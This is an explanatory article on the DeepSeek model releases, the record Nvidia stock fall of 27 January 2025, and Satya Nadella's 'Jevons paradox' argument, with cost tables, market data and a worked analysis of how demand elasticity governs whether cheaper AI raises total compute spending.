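# Satya Nadella's "Jevons paradox strikes again" post and the DeepSeek stock fall of January 2025

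## What did DeepSeek release, and why did AI stocks fall on 27 January 2025?

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, lost about $589 billion of market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a small firm in Hangzhou, China, which had released AI models close to the best American ones and had reported a very low cost for training one of them. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded with a social media post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again". The Jevons paradox occurs when people use a resource (coal, in the original example) more efficiently and end up consuming more of it in total. Nadella expected the same to happen with AI.

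A language model handles text in tokens, units about the length of a short word or part of one. The company behind the model pays for two kinds of computation, or "compute". Training is the computation that produces the model before anyone uses it, and it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time it answers, so its cost grows with use. Both happen mostly on GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells, and engineers measure the work in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The DeepSeek figure that was widely reported in January 2025 was a training cost and did not include inference.

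### V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

DeepSeek released its general-purpose model V3 on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. The model uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. Its design, called a "mixture of experts", splits much of the network into many small sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them, so each token needs only as much arithmetic as it would in a much smaller model. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit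 numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to process, but this saves less than half of the memory and time because parts of the calculation still need longer numbers.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and DeepSeek made it by further training V3's base version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewarding the model for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, without prescribing how it should reach them. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI.

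DeepSeek let anyone download R1's parameters for free, and it also sold access to the model at a low price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The price alone does not show DeepSeek's costs. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and pointed out that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, which got very little attention.

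### What the $5.576 million covered

V3's cost figure comes from the technical report, where the engineers multiplied GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
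| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chips were 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China to comply with export rules. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with the same computing power but slower links between chips. The $5.576 million is what it would have cost to rent them for one successful run. Right after giving that total, the engineers wrote that it excludes earlier research and the test runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

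The run itself does seem to have been that cheap. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the institute Ai2, compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3 405B, the leading open model until then, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, which he wrote before R1 came out. Meta had used 30.8 million GPU hours to train Llama, about eleven times V3's total. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for most of the difference.

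The gap looks wider in dollars than in GPU hours. Taboga cites a Stanford AI Index estimate of $170 million for the same Llama model, about thirty times V3's figure. But at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, Meta's GPU hours would have cost about $62 million. A good part of the thirtyfold gap therefore comes from how each estimator priced an hour of computing.

It is harder to settle what it costs to run a company capable of such a training run. Lambert guessed that experiments before the final run used two to four times its compute, which would add $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. He estimated that operating DeepSeek for a full year cost closer to $500 million, based on a fleet of well over 10,000 GPUs, electricity above $10 million a year, and pay for a technical team large enough that the paper lists 139 names. Lambert acknowledged that he did not know Chinese costs well,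 or whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips.

Patel and colleagues gave higher estimates. They put DeepSeek's access at around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, its server spending at about $1.6 billion and its operating costs at $944 million. However, DeepSeek shares those machines with High-Flyer, which uses them for trading as well as research. The count also includes about 10,000 H100s, and whether DeepSeek had them is disputed. Reuters, carried by CTV News, reported that American officials believed DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export controls, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

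This is consistent with the $5.576 million figure, which was never meant as the cost of a whole laboratory, but it rules out the popular reading that anyone with $6 million could now build a leading model. For an investor in chips, the useful comparison is probably between whole companies, and that gap is still large. Lambert compared his figure of $500 million a year for DeepSeek with the annual spending of American technology companies on AI models, which was nearing or passing $10 billion.

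### How V3's figure became R1's

The news stories of late January were mostly about R1, but DeepSeek's researchers had not yet published its cost. They first did so in the version of their paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. They had used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a trial model that learned to reason through rewards alone, and then for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 GPU hours. The total is 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the usual $2 per GPU hour.

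Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this sum is in addition to the cost of V3, for a total of about $5.87 million, although its subheading gives the cost of making the model as $300,000. The $294,000 again leaves out preparatory work, including experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because the amount would reveal how many GPUs it had. The $294,000 figure counts against that suspicion, as does the company's later account that the training needed a quarter of the cluster that had trained V3.

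In the meantime, journalists and analysts had used V3's number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* blamed the crash on DeepSeek's new release and gave its advantage as "11 times less hardware cost", which is V3's ratio to Llama. A Deutsche Bank memo to clients linked the training cost to the launch of DeepSeek's app in January, and misprinted the figure as "USD6bn". *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, a research paper from March 2026, still gives "under $6 million" as the training cost of R1. The error is small in dollars, since R1 added so little, but it matters more for the timing because it hides that the number was a month old when the market fell.

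### The fall and the partial rebound

Reports from the day give different numbers partly because journalists filed at different hours. Nvidia opened about 12.5 percent down, according to a MarketWatch story that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. By early afternoon in New York, it had lost more than 15 percent and $500 billion in market value, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). It closed down 17 percent, a loss of $589 billion. The previous one-day record was also Nvidia's, a loss of about $279 billion in September 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that The Edge Singapore ran as *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*.

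The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down 1.5 percent, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite closed down 3.1 percent. Yet 351 of the stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Milwaukee Independent. The closing prices show that the losses were concentrated in a small group of companies. The prices for several chip makers come from The Hill's *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* (2025).

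| Company | Role in AI | Change at the close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs GPUs | −17.0% | Taboga |
| Broadcom | Designs AI and networking chips | −17.4% | *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips | −13.3% | *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* |
| Oracle | Builds data centres | −13.8% | *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* |
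| Vistra | Generates electricity | −28.3% | Milwaukee Independent |
| Constellation Energy | Generates electricity | −20.8% | Milwaukee Independent |
| Alphabet | Buys chips, sells AI and computing | −4.2% | Taboga |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, sells AI and computing | −2.1% | Taboga |
| Amazon | Buys chips, sells computing | +0.2% | Taboga |
| Meta | Buys chips for its own products | +1.9% | Taboga |

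The worst performer in the S&P 500 was a power company. Vistra and Constellation had risen sharply in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of electricity. Utilities whose share prices depended less on that expectation held up, and Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* reported that Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power all rose that day.

Stocks recovered some of their losses on Tuesday. Nvidia rose 8.8 percent, the Nasdaq 2 percent and the S&P 500 0.9 percent, the Associated Press reported in ClickOrlando's *Stock market today* (2025). Nvidia had fallen 17 percent on Monday, so it was still about 10 percent below Friday's price. Broadcom rose only 2.6 percent and Constellation 1.4 percent.

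### What the sellers were thinking

Investors who sold reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a leading model with a small fraction of the usual GPU hours, American companies could copy its published methods and train each new model with fewer chips. Those companies could then cut their capital expenditure, the money they put into lasting assets such as data centres. Most of Nvidia's expected profit came from that spending, and power producers hoped to benefit from it too.

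A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so a modest cut to expected growth can lower it sharply at once. Nvidia was especially exposed because its shares had risen from under $20 to over $140 in less than two years, and the plans that justified that price were new. In the week before the fall, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, a $100 billion venture to build data centres, and Meta had said it would spend up to $65 billion in 2025. Analysts at the bank Jefferies wrote to clients that DeepSeek might disrupt a business model that "relies on high end chips and extensive computing power".

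The pattern of losses fits this account better than a general loss of faith in AI. If investors had decided that AI was worth less than they thought, Meta and Microsoft should have fallen sharply, because both had committed tens of billions of dollars to it. Instead, Meta's stock rose. Investors seem to have been betting that companies would spend less on chips, which would hurt chipmakers and help their customers.

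An event study, Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), gives similar evidence. It measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that general market factors do not explain, over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. American AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent. Among other companies, those whose managers had talked about generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 did 1.2 percentage points better than those whose managers had not, a gain Zhao estimates at roughly $200 billion in total. The paper is a preliminary draft. Its window also includes Tuesday's rebound and the Stargate announcement, so the 4.6 percent figure is a poor measure of Monday's shock, and the more interesting result is that the effects on sellers and users of AI had opposite signs.

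Early in their reasoning, the sellers assumed that fewer chips per model would mean fewer chips in total. That is true only if companies keep training about as many models, of about the same size, and people use them about as much as before. The V3 figure was a training cost, so it could not settle whether those conditions would hold. In a statement that Monday, Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work and added that inference needs large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Nadella challenged the same assumption in his post.

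### Why that Monday?

If DeepSeek's low training cost caused the fall, it is odd that investors didn't sell in December, when V3's cost table became public. R1 had also been out for a week, and specialists had seen its importance immediately. The newsletter AI Street found a detailed explanation of the model dated 21 January. Another newsletter, Surface Area, recalled that by Thursday 23 January people had already debated nearly every angle, including how much DeepSeek had really spent, and that the market still moved little on Thursday and Friday. On Friday 24 January, Meta announced a bigger AI budget, and its shares rose to a record high.

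Something other than the evidence about costs changed over the weekend. One candidate is the popularity of DeepSeek's app, which Zhao says overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on Sunday 26 January. Monday was the first chance to trade on that news. But it was an odd reason to sell Nvidia, because a popular app threatens OpenAI, while millions of new users need more inference, and so more chips. The ranking probably contributed to the fall by forcing investors to notice DeepSeek.

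The other candidate is "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", a 12,000-word essay that Jeffrey Emanuel, a Brooklyn blogger and former hedge fund analyst, published on Friday 24 January. According to the summary in Willison (2025), *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, the essay attributed Nvidia's dominance to good driver software, CUDA (the company's programming platform, the industry standard by then), fast connections between chips, and profits large enough to fund the next round of research. Emanuel saw several threats to Nvidia, including DeepSeek. Only 35 people read the post on the Saturday, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. Then the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their combined following of more than four million.

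The essay is in one way a more plausible cause than the app, because it argued for selling Nvidia. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine relayed online talk that it had been an important catalyst, and hedge funds paid Emanuel $1,000 an hour for phone calls the following week. But those calls came after the crash and are evidence only that the essay was famous by then. An essay about Nvidia's competitive position also does not obviously explain why a Texan power company's shares fell 28 percent.

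Because the app's rise and the essay's spread happened on the same weekend, daily share prices cannot separate their effects. Taboga does not try to isolate any cause, because companies were also reporting quarterly earnings, which move prices too. Measures of attention help a little. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of one social network, puts the peak of mainstream interest on 27 January, a week after machine-learning circles had taken up R1. In Zhao's data, American searches for "DeepSeek" jumped on the day of release, kept climbing, and peaked on the 28th, the day after the crash, so the fall caused some of the attention.

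The most likely explanation is that R1 made people take V3's December cost figure seriously, by showing that the same cheap base could support a model as good as o1, and that the news then spread over the weekend from specialists to other shareholders. An investor who had understood the cost table in December had little reason to sell while others were calm. By Sunday night, that investor could see other shareholders getting nervous, which was a reason to sell on Monday morning whatever they thought of the table.

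## What did Nadella claim, and when would it be true?

Nadella wrote his post late that same Sunday, 26 January, US west coast time, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The Verge reports that he posted early on Monday morning, hours before American stock markets opened, which is probably the same moment in east coast time. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* places the post after investors had sold, but the two news reports give more precise times. Nadella was therefore responding to the weekend's alarm about DeepSeek, and could not yet know that Nvidia would lose $589 billion.

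### The post and what Nadella added to it

Nadella posted two sentences on both X and LinkedIn. He said that the Jevons paradox had struck again, then wrote that "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket" and that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Fortune (2025) reproduced the X version, and Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, quoted the same words from LinkedIn. Nadella also shared Wikipedia's article on the paradox, according to NPR Illinois' *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). He gave no figures and did not mention chips.

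He had sounded less relaxed the week before. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, he called DeepSeek's model "super impressive" and said, "We should take the developments out of China very, very seriously", as Rogelberg reported. He also gathered his senior staff in a virtual war room to plan a response, according to the news digest OODA Loop. He evidently saw DeepSeek as a competitor, though he also expected cheaper models to enlarge the market.

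Nadella made the argument at greater length on Microsoft's quarterly earnings call on 29 January (Microsoft, 2025). He told investors that inference typically became more than twice as cost-effective with each generation of hardware, and more than ten times with each generation of models, because of better software. As AI became more efficient, he said, there would be "exponentially more demand". When Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, asked about DeepSeek, Nadella compared it to the time when companies stopped running their own servers and began renting computing over the internet: "More people bought servers, except it was called cloud." He said that when token prices fall, people can consume more and developers write more apps, which was "all good news" for a hyperscaler, a company that rents out computing from very large data centres.

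Part of this answer does not depend on the Jevons paradox. If better software had been making inference ten times cheaper with every model generation, Microsoft's planners already expected gains like DeepSeek's and had no reason to cancel data centres because of them. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also said on the same call that demand for AI services exceeded what the company could supply. A company with customers waiting can use any freed chips at once, without cutting prices. But Hood expected supply to roughly match near-term demand by the middle of 2025, and after that Nadella's argument would depend on new demand.

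In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella whether demand for intelligence really depends on price. Patel said he already paid about two cents per million tokens and would rather have a smarter model than a cheaper one. Nadella answered that intelligence had to get "better and cheaper", and that any breakthrough in performance per token "just brings more demand". He again cited the cloud as a precedent, saying that Microsoft had sold little server software in India but that its cloud business there had grown far larger.

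The cloud is a weaker precedent than it sounds. It made computing cheaper, but it also let customers pay for what they used instead of buying a licence, and adjust how much they rented as their needs changed. A small Indian company might have signed up for those reasons at almost any reasonable price. The example supports the idea that demand grows when computing becomes cheaper and easier to buy, but we can't tell from it how much of the growth came from the price.

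Nadella's confidence varied. According to The Verge, he predicted on a podcast in December 2024 that there would be "a governor" on how much companies would chase AI, because economic reality would set in. By 18 March 2025 he was telling the annual meeting of Madrona, a venture capital firm, that "The world will need more compute", according to Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet*. That claim is stronger than the one in his post, which was only about how much people would use AI.

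### Jevons on coal

In the 1860s, members of the British parliament were asking whether the country's industrial supremacy could outlast its coal. William Stanley Jevons, an economist in his twenties who hoped to make his name, wrote a book on the question in one summer, according to Clark and Foster (2001), in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*. In that book, *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons rejected the common assumption that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer, calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically means using less of it.

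Jevons explained the mechanism with blast furnaces. An industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each burns. If ironmasters learn to make iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before, although each burns less. Even if the iron industry does not grow enough for that, he added, cheap iron still helps other industries that burn coal.

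Jevons's best evidence came from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third of what it had been, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Those figures imply that they made more than thirty times as much iron. But the comparison is only of before and after, so some of the growth may have had other causes.

Jevons excluded household fires from the argument, though they burned about a third of all coal used. He thought that coal saved at home would mostly stay in the ground for later generations, presumably because a family wants no more heat once the room is warm. He expected the largest effects where an engine was almost cheap enough to replace another way of doing the work. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that, in Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers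 made steam cheaper than horses, and people started burning coal for work that had never used any. In 1865 the steam plough was close to that point, costing about as much to run as a team of horses.

Nadella made the same point on the earnings call when he said a leading model that is too expensive to serve "won't generate any demand". The analogy with coal probably works best here. A modest price cut can increase demand enormously when it makes AI cheaper than the usual way of doing a job, but only slightly when AI is already so cheap that nobody thinks about the price.

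Jevons's example involves two goods, iron and coal, and only the effect on coal is surprising. People buy more iron when it gets cheaper, as expected, but they also burn more coal in total even though each ton of iron needs less. In AI, tokens correspond to the iron and compute to the coal. Nadella's post predicted only that people would use more AI as it became cheaper, which is true of most goods and is no paradox. To reassure Nvidia shareholders, he needed to claim that total use of compute would rise even as each token needed less.

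### How much more would people have to use?

Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Suppose engineers halve the compute needed for each answer. If people keep asking the same number of questions, total compute falls by 50 percent. If they ask 40 percent more, it falls by only 30 percent, so 40 percent of the expected saving is lost, a rebound of 40 percent. If they ask twice as many, total compute is unchanged and the rebound is 100 percent. A Jevons paradox is a rebound above 100 percent, which means total compute rises.

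How large the rebound is depends on the price elasticity of demand, which tells us by what percentage the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it e, and assume for simplicity that it is the same at every price. Then

use = A × price^(−e)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are. Spending is price multiplied by use, so

spending = A × price^(1−e)

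Now suppose the price falls only because each token needs less compute, while the cost of an hour on a chip and sellers' profit margins stay the same. Each dollar customers spend then buys as much compute as before, so total compute changes in proportion to spending. The table shows the results of a tenfold fall in price, as multiples of the original amounts.

| Elasticity (e) | Use | Spending | Total compute | Rebound |
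|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 340% |

Use rises in every row, so the prediction in Nadella's post always comes true. But with an elasticity of 0.5, people use AI more than three times as much and demand for chips still falls by two thirds, as the investors who sold Nvidia shares feared. Chip demand grows only if the elasticity is greater than 1. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh as much for R1's output as OpenAI charged for o1-preview's. If the whole market moved to DeepSeek's price because of efficiency alone, people would have to use 27 times as many tokens to keep the same chips busy.

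The threshold of 1 depends on why the price falls. If a seller cuts its price by giving up profit, each token needs as much compute as before, so any extra use requires more chips. This may explain some of DeepSeek's low price, since SemiAnalysis analysts thought the company was selling at cost. If sellers instead keep some of the efficiency gain as profit, demand has to respond more strongly for total compute to rise. For example, if efficiency rises tenfold but the price falls only fivefold, e must be above about 1.43.

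If hardware also gets cheaper, the world could need more compute, as Nadella told Madrona, without Nvidia selling any more in dollars. Nadella's own figures are a twofold improvement from a new generation of chips and a tenfold improvement from a new generation of models. If together they cut the price of a token by a factor of twenty, and e is 1, people use twenty times as many tokens. Each token needs a tenth of the compute, so total compute doubles. But each unit of compute costs half as much, so companies spend no more on chips than before.

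All of this concerns inference, but investors were frightened by a training cost. The buyer of training compute is the AI company itself. If it sets a fixed training budget and spends all of it, its elasticity is exactly 1. When training gets more efficient, it buys the same amount of compute and gets a better model. The investors who sold would be right only if AI companies cut their training budgets, and Nadella would be right about training only if they raised them because each dollar now bought more.

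### Better models and hungrier designs

The formula with a constant A describes movement along one demand curve, where only the price changes. Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that AI had to get better as well as cheaper, and better models shift the whole curve, because people would use them more even at the old price. This makes the elasticity, e, hard to estimate from market data. If the price falls tenfold and use rises 32-fold, e appears to be 1.5. But if better models alone would have made use 3.2 times as large, the lower price accounts for only a tenfold rise, and e is 1. A chipmaker earns the same in both cases, but in the second, efficiency alone would have left chip demand flat, and the growth came from better models.

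AI agents blur this distinction. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, and Nadella expected agents to multiply the use of compute because one person can start programs that start many others. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) modeled a similar idea using firms that buy tokens and sell services. Each firm chooses how elaborate to make its agents. A simple design sends the language model one prompt, while a more elaborate one has it reason at length, use other software and keep more information in memory. The elaborate design gives better results but uses more tokens for each service sold, so it is profitable only when tokens are cheap.

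In their model, the elasticity is therefore the sum of two effects. In a hypothetical example, when tokens get one percent cheaper, firms sell 0.6 percent more services and redesign each service to use 0.7 percent more tokens. The first effect alone would leave e below 1 and reduce spending on tokens, but together they bring e to about 1.3, so spending rises. Zhang and Zhang also expect sudden jumps in token use when the price falls far enough for firms to replace single prompts with agents that take hundreds of steps, much as Jevons expected with the steam plough.

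The paper describes the redesign as a shift in the demand curve. But the lower price causes the redesign, so the long-run elasticity should include it. e could be below 1 in the month after a price cut and above 1 a year later, once firms have rebuilt their software. This would help Nadella's case, since Nvidia's investors care about years of sales. However, the paper uses theory and simulation. It proves that spending rises if firms' designs respond strongly enough to the price, but it doesn't measure whether real firms respond that strongly.

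Firms can also design their systems to use fewer tokens. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026), Nadella told an investor conference in March 2026 that he had been asking why "we" were "spending so many tokens". He also said he expected everyone to start using ordinary software tools to save tokens over the next year. As with any other saving, this would raise total token use only if people responded by giving AI enough additional work. Jevons would have predicted that the savings go into new uses.

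### Who profits from a commodity?

The word "commodity" in the post is also ambiguous. In everyday speech it can mean something everybody uses. In economics it usually means a good that buyers consider much the same whoever makes it, so sellers compete on price and have thin profit margins. A good can be a commodity in both senses, as coal was.

Jevons cited a maxim of trade that a low rate of profit on a large business earns more than a high rate on a small one. Whether it does depends on how much sales grow and how far the margin falls. For example, AI companies might sell $100 worth of tokens, spend $50 on compute and keep $50. If the price then falls tenfold and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, their sales rise to $316. If competition also cuts their margin from 50 percent to 10 percent, they keep about $32 and spend about $285 on compute. Customers use 32 times as many tokens and spend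 3.2 times as much on them. Compute suppliers receive 5.7 times as much, but the AI companies' profit falls by more than a third.

Jevons also doubted that a country could stay ahead through inventions that were "as open to our commercial competitors as to ourselves". DeepSeek had published its methods and released R1's parameters, so its rivals could copy much of the efficiency gain and would probably have to pass it on to customers. Nadella seemed to accept this for models, saying on the earnings call that DeepSeek's innovations would become commoditised and that customers would be the big beneficiaries. He was more optimistic about Microsoft's main business. He told Dwarkesh Patel that "At scale, nothing is commodity", because running data centres worldwide takes rare know-how.

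Even a large rise in chip demand might not benefit Nvidia's shareholders, since other companies could supply the new chips. Jevons made his worst mistake about a similar kind of substitution. He was right that industry would want ever more power, but, as Clark and Foster point out, he underestimated petroleum and hydroelectricity as substitutes for coal.

Microsoft's position differed from Nvidia's because it bought chips and rented computing as well as selling it. Nadella told Patel that companies and governments would build too many data centres and that prices would fall. He was "thrilled" that Microsoft would lease a lot of that capacity in 2027 and 2028. If he was right, Microsoft would get cheap computing at the expense of whoever had built the data centres.

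## Who made the same argument, and what did critics answer?

Over the next four weeks, several other people in the technology industry told investors they had misread DeepSeek. They agreed with Nadella that cheaper AI was good news but gave different reasons, and some made stronger claims than he had about spending and chips.

### A bigger market for computing

Pat Gelsinger, who had stepped down as Intel's chief executive in December, wrote on X within a day of the crash that making computing "dramatically cheaper will expand the market for it" (Colvin, 2025, *Ex–Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger sees 3 reasons for optimism*). In a longer LinkedIn post, which a Korean blogger copied in full (hyeok, 2025, *DeepSeek 쇼크로부터 우리가 얻어가야할 교훈들 + 반론*), he argued that computing "obeys the gas law", meaning that it expands to fill whatever capital, power and cooling are available. He thought AI was still orders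 of magnitude too expensive to go into everything, and said he was buying Nvidia and other AI shares that day.

In *Wisdom*, a follow-up post a week later, Gelsinger (2025) equated his gas law with the "Jevons effect". The two differ slightly, because a gas fills its container without enlarging it. Taken literally, the gas law means that companies spend their whole computing budget however cheap computing gets, which is an elasticity of 1 and leaves chip sales unchanged. The market grows only if companies raise their budgets or new companies start buying. hyeok illustrated the second possibility with invented numbers. If 100 companies each need 100 GPUs to run their own models, they buy 10,000. If a model like R1 needs only 10 GPUs and 10,000 companies run it, they buy 100,000.

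Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on 6 February in the *AMZN Q4 2024 Earnings Call* that some people assumed cheaper inference would reduce total spending on technology, but "we have never seen that to be the case". When Amazon began renting out computing in 2006, at ten cents an hour, people expected customers to spend much less on infrastructure. According to Jassy, customers paid less per unit, but then thought of projects that had been too expensive before and usually ended up spending more in total.

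Unlike Nadella's post, that implies an elasticity above 1. But many of Amazon's customers were closing their own server rooms and moving the work to Amazon, so their Amazon bills would have risen even if their total spending had not. Amazon can see those bills much better than what its customers saved elsewhere. Jassy also needed shareholders to expect demand to grow because, as GeekWire reported, Amazon planned capital expenditure of more than $100 billion in 2025, mostly for AI, up from about $78 billion.

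Bank of America's analysts were more interested in software companies. McKenna (2025), in *Why DeepSeek is great news for Microsoft and software stocks*, quotes a note of 28 January that predicted businesses would adopt AI tools faster as they became "simultaneously smarter and cheaper", and called this the Jevons paradox. The analysts expected software companies to report some extra revenue in the second half of 2025 and meaningful amounts in 2026 or 2027. They were evidently less sure that businesses would need more chips. In a separate note, one of them warned that Oracle, which rents out Nvidia's chips, could lose business if customers needed much less computing power.

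### More computing for each answer

Nvidia argued that future models would need more computing for each task. TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'* printed the company's statement of 27 January, which listed three "scaling laws", meaning ways to improve a model by using more compute. A company can train the model on more text, train it further afterwards (as DeepSeek did with rewards for correct answers), or let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Nellis (2025) noted in *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* that DeepSeek was struggling that day to serve all its new users.

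Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lost nearly 20 percent of his personal wealth when the company's stock fell. In February he told an interviewer that investors had a wrong "mental model" in which AI consisted of initial training followed by inference (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). He predicted that teaching models to reason would also take enormous computing power. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1, with only about 5 percent of the GPU hours that V3 had needed.

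Jevons's ironmakers burned less coal for each ton of iron, but Huang expected each answer to take more computing because longer reasoning improves answers. If he was right, chip demand could grow even without a fall in token prices.

DeepSeek's models may also have needed more chips than their low price suggested. An executive at the Korean company Naver Cloud, whose comments hyeok reproduced, said that a mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory. The chips have to hold all of V3's parameters, including those it does not use for a given token, and memory often determines how many GPUs an operator needs. The executive also said that one American hosting company charged more for V3 than for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters.

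Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the least certain of the group. On Meta's earnings call on 29 January, he said that the industry was already likely to shift computing from training towards inference (transcript in Fortune, 2025). He said this would not reduce the need for computing, because Meta could use more of it to improve each answer and had billions of people to serve. But when an analyst asked what DeepSeek meant for Meta's investment, he said it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion". He said this even though Meta had just announced its bigger AI budget, which gave him a motive to sound more certain.

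Meta's assistant was free, so cheaper tokens would not attract users by lowering its price. They would affect chip demand mainly by changing how much computing Meta chose to give each user.

### Where the savings from training go

Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* directly addressed the training cost that had first alarmed investors. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay mainly to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China, which would hold back his Chinese rivals.

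Amodei asked readers to imagine that a model costing $1 million to train can solve 20 percent of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. If engineers double the efficiency of training, the 40 percent model costs $5 million. He said that companies spend the $5 million they save on training a smarter model, "limited only by the company's financial resources".

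In his example, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 20 percentage points, so performance grows with the logarithm of compute. Suppose a company earns V × ln(c) from a model trained with c units of compute, where V is a constant, and pays a price p for each unit. Its profit is

V × ln(c) − p × c

which is highest when c = V/p. The company's spending, p × c, therefore equals V at any price. If better methods halve the price of a unit, the company buys twice as many units and spends exactly as much as before.

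This gives an elasticity of 1, so DeepSeek's methods would not change the demand for training chips. Amodei, however, expected budgets to keep rising. Efficiency would cause that only if each further step in ability were worth more to the company than the last. He suggested this by comparing a tenfold increase in spending to the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD, but he did not measure how much more the company would earn from that difference.

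Amodei also denied that V3 was a surprise. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He put V3 about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so the two factors together would make it normal for V3 to cost one eighth as much. Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with the "few $10M's" that he said Anthropic had spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the release did not change the trend, he found Nvidia's 17 percent fall "baffling". The fall is easier to explain if many shareholders did not know about the trend, which specialists followed closely.

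### How an obscure term became common

Economists had mostly forgotten the Jevons paradox until the oil crisis of the 1970s, according to NPR's Planet Money newsletter. A few were already applying it to AI before Nadella's post. At the American economists' annual meeting in January 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford used it to discuss jobs, noting that airlines needed more pilots after jets made each pilot far more productive. The term reached a much wider public after the post. Haldar's *The Personal Side of Jevons Paradox in the Age of AI* describes a massive spike in Google searches for it in January and February.

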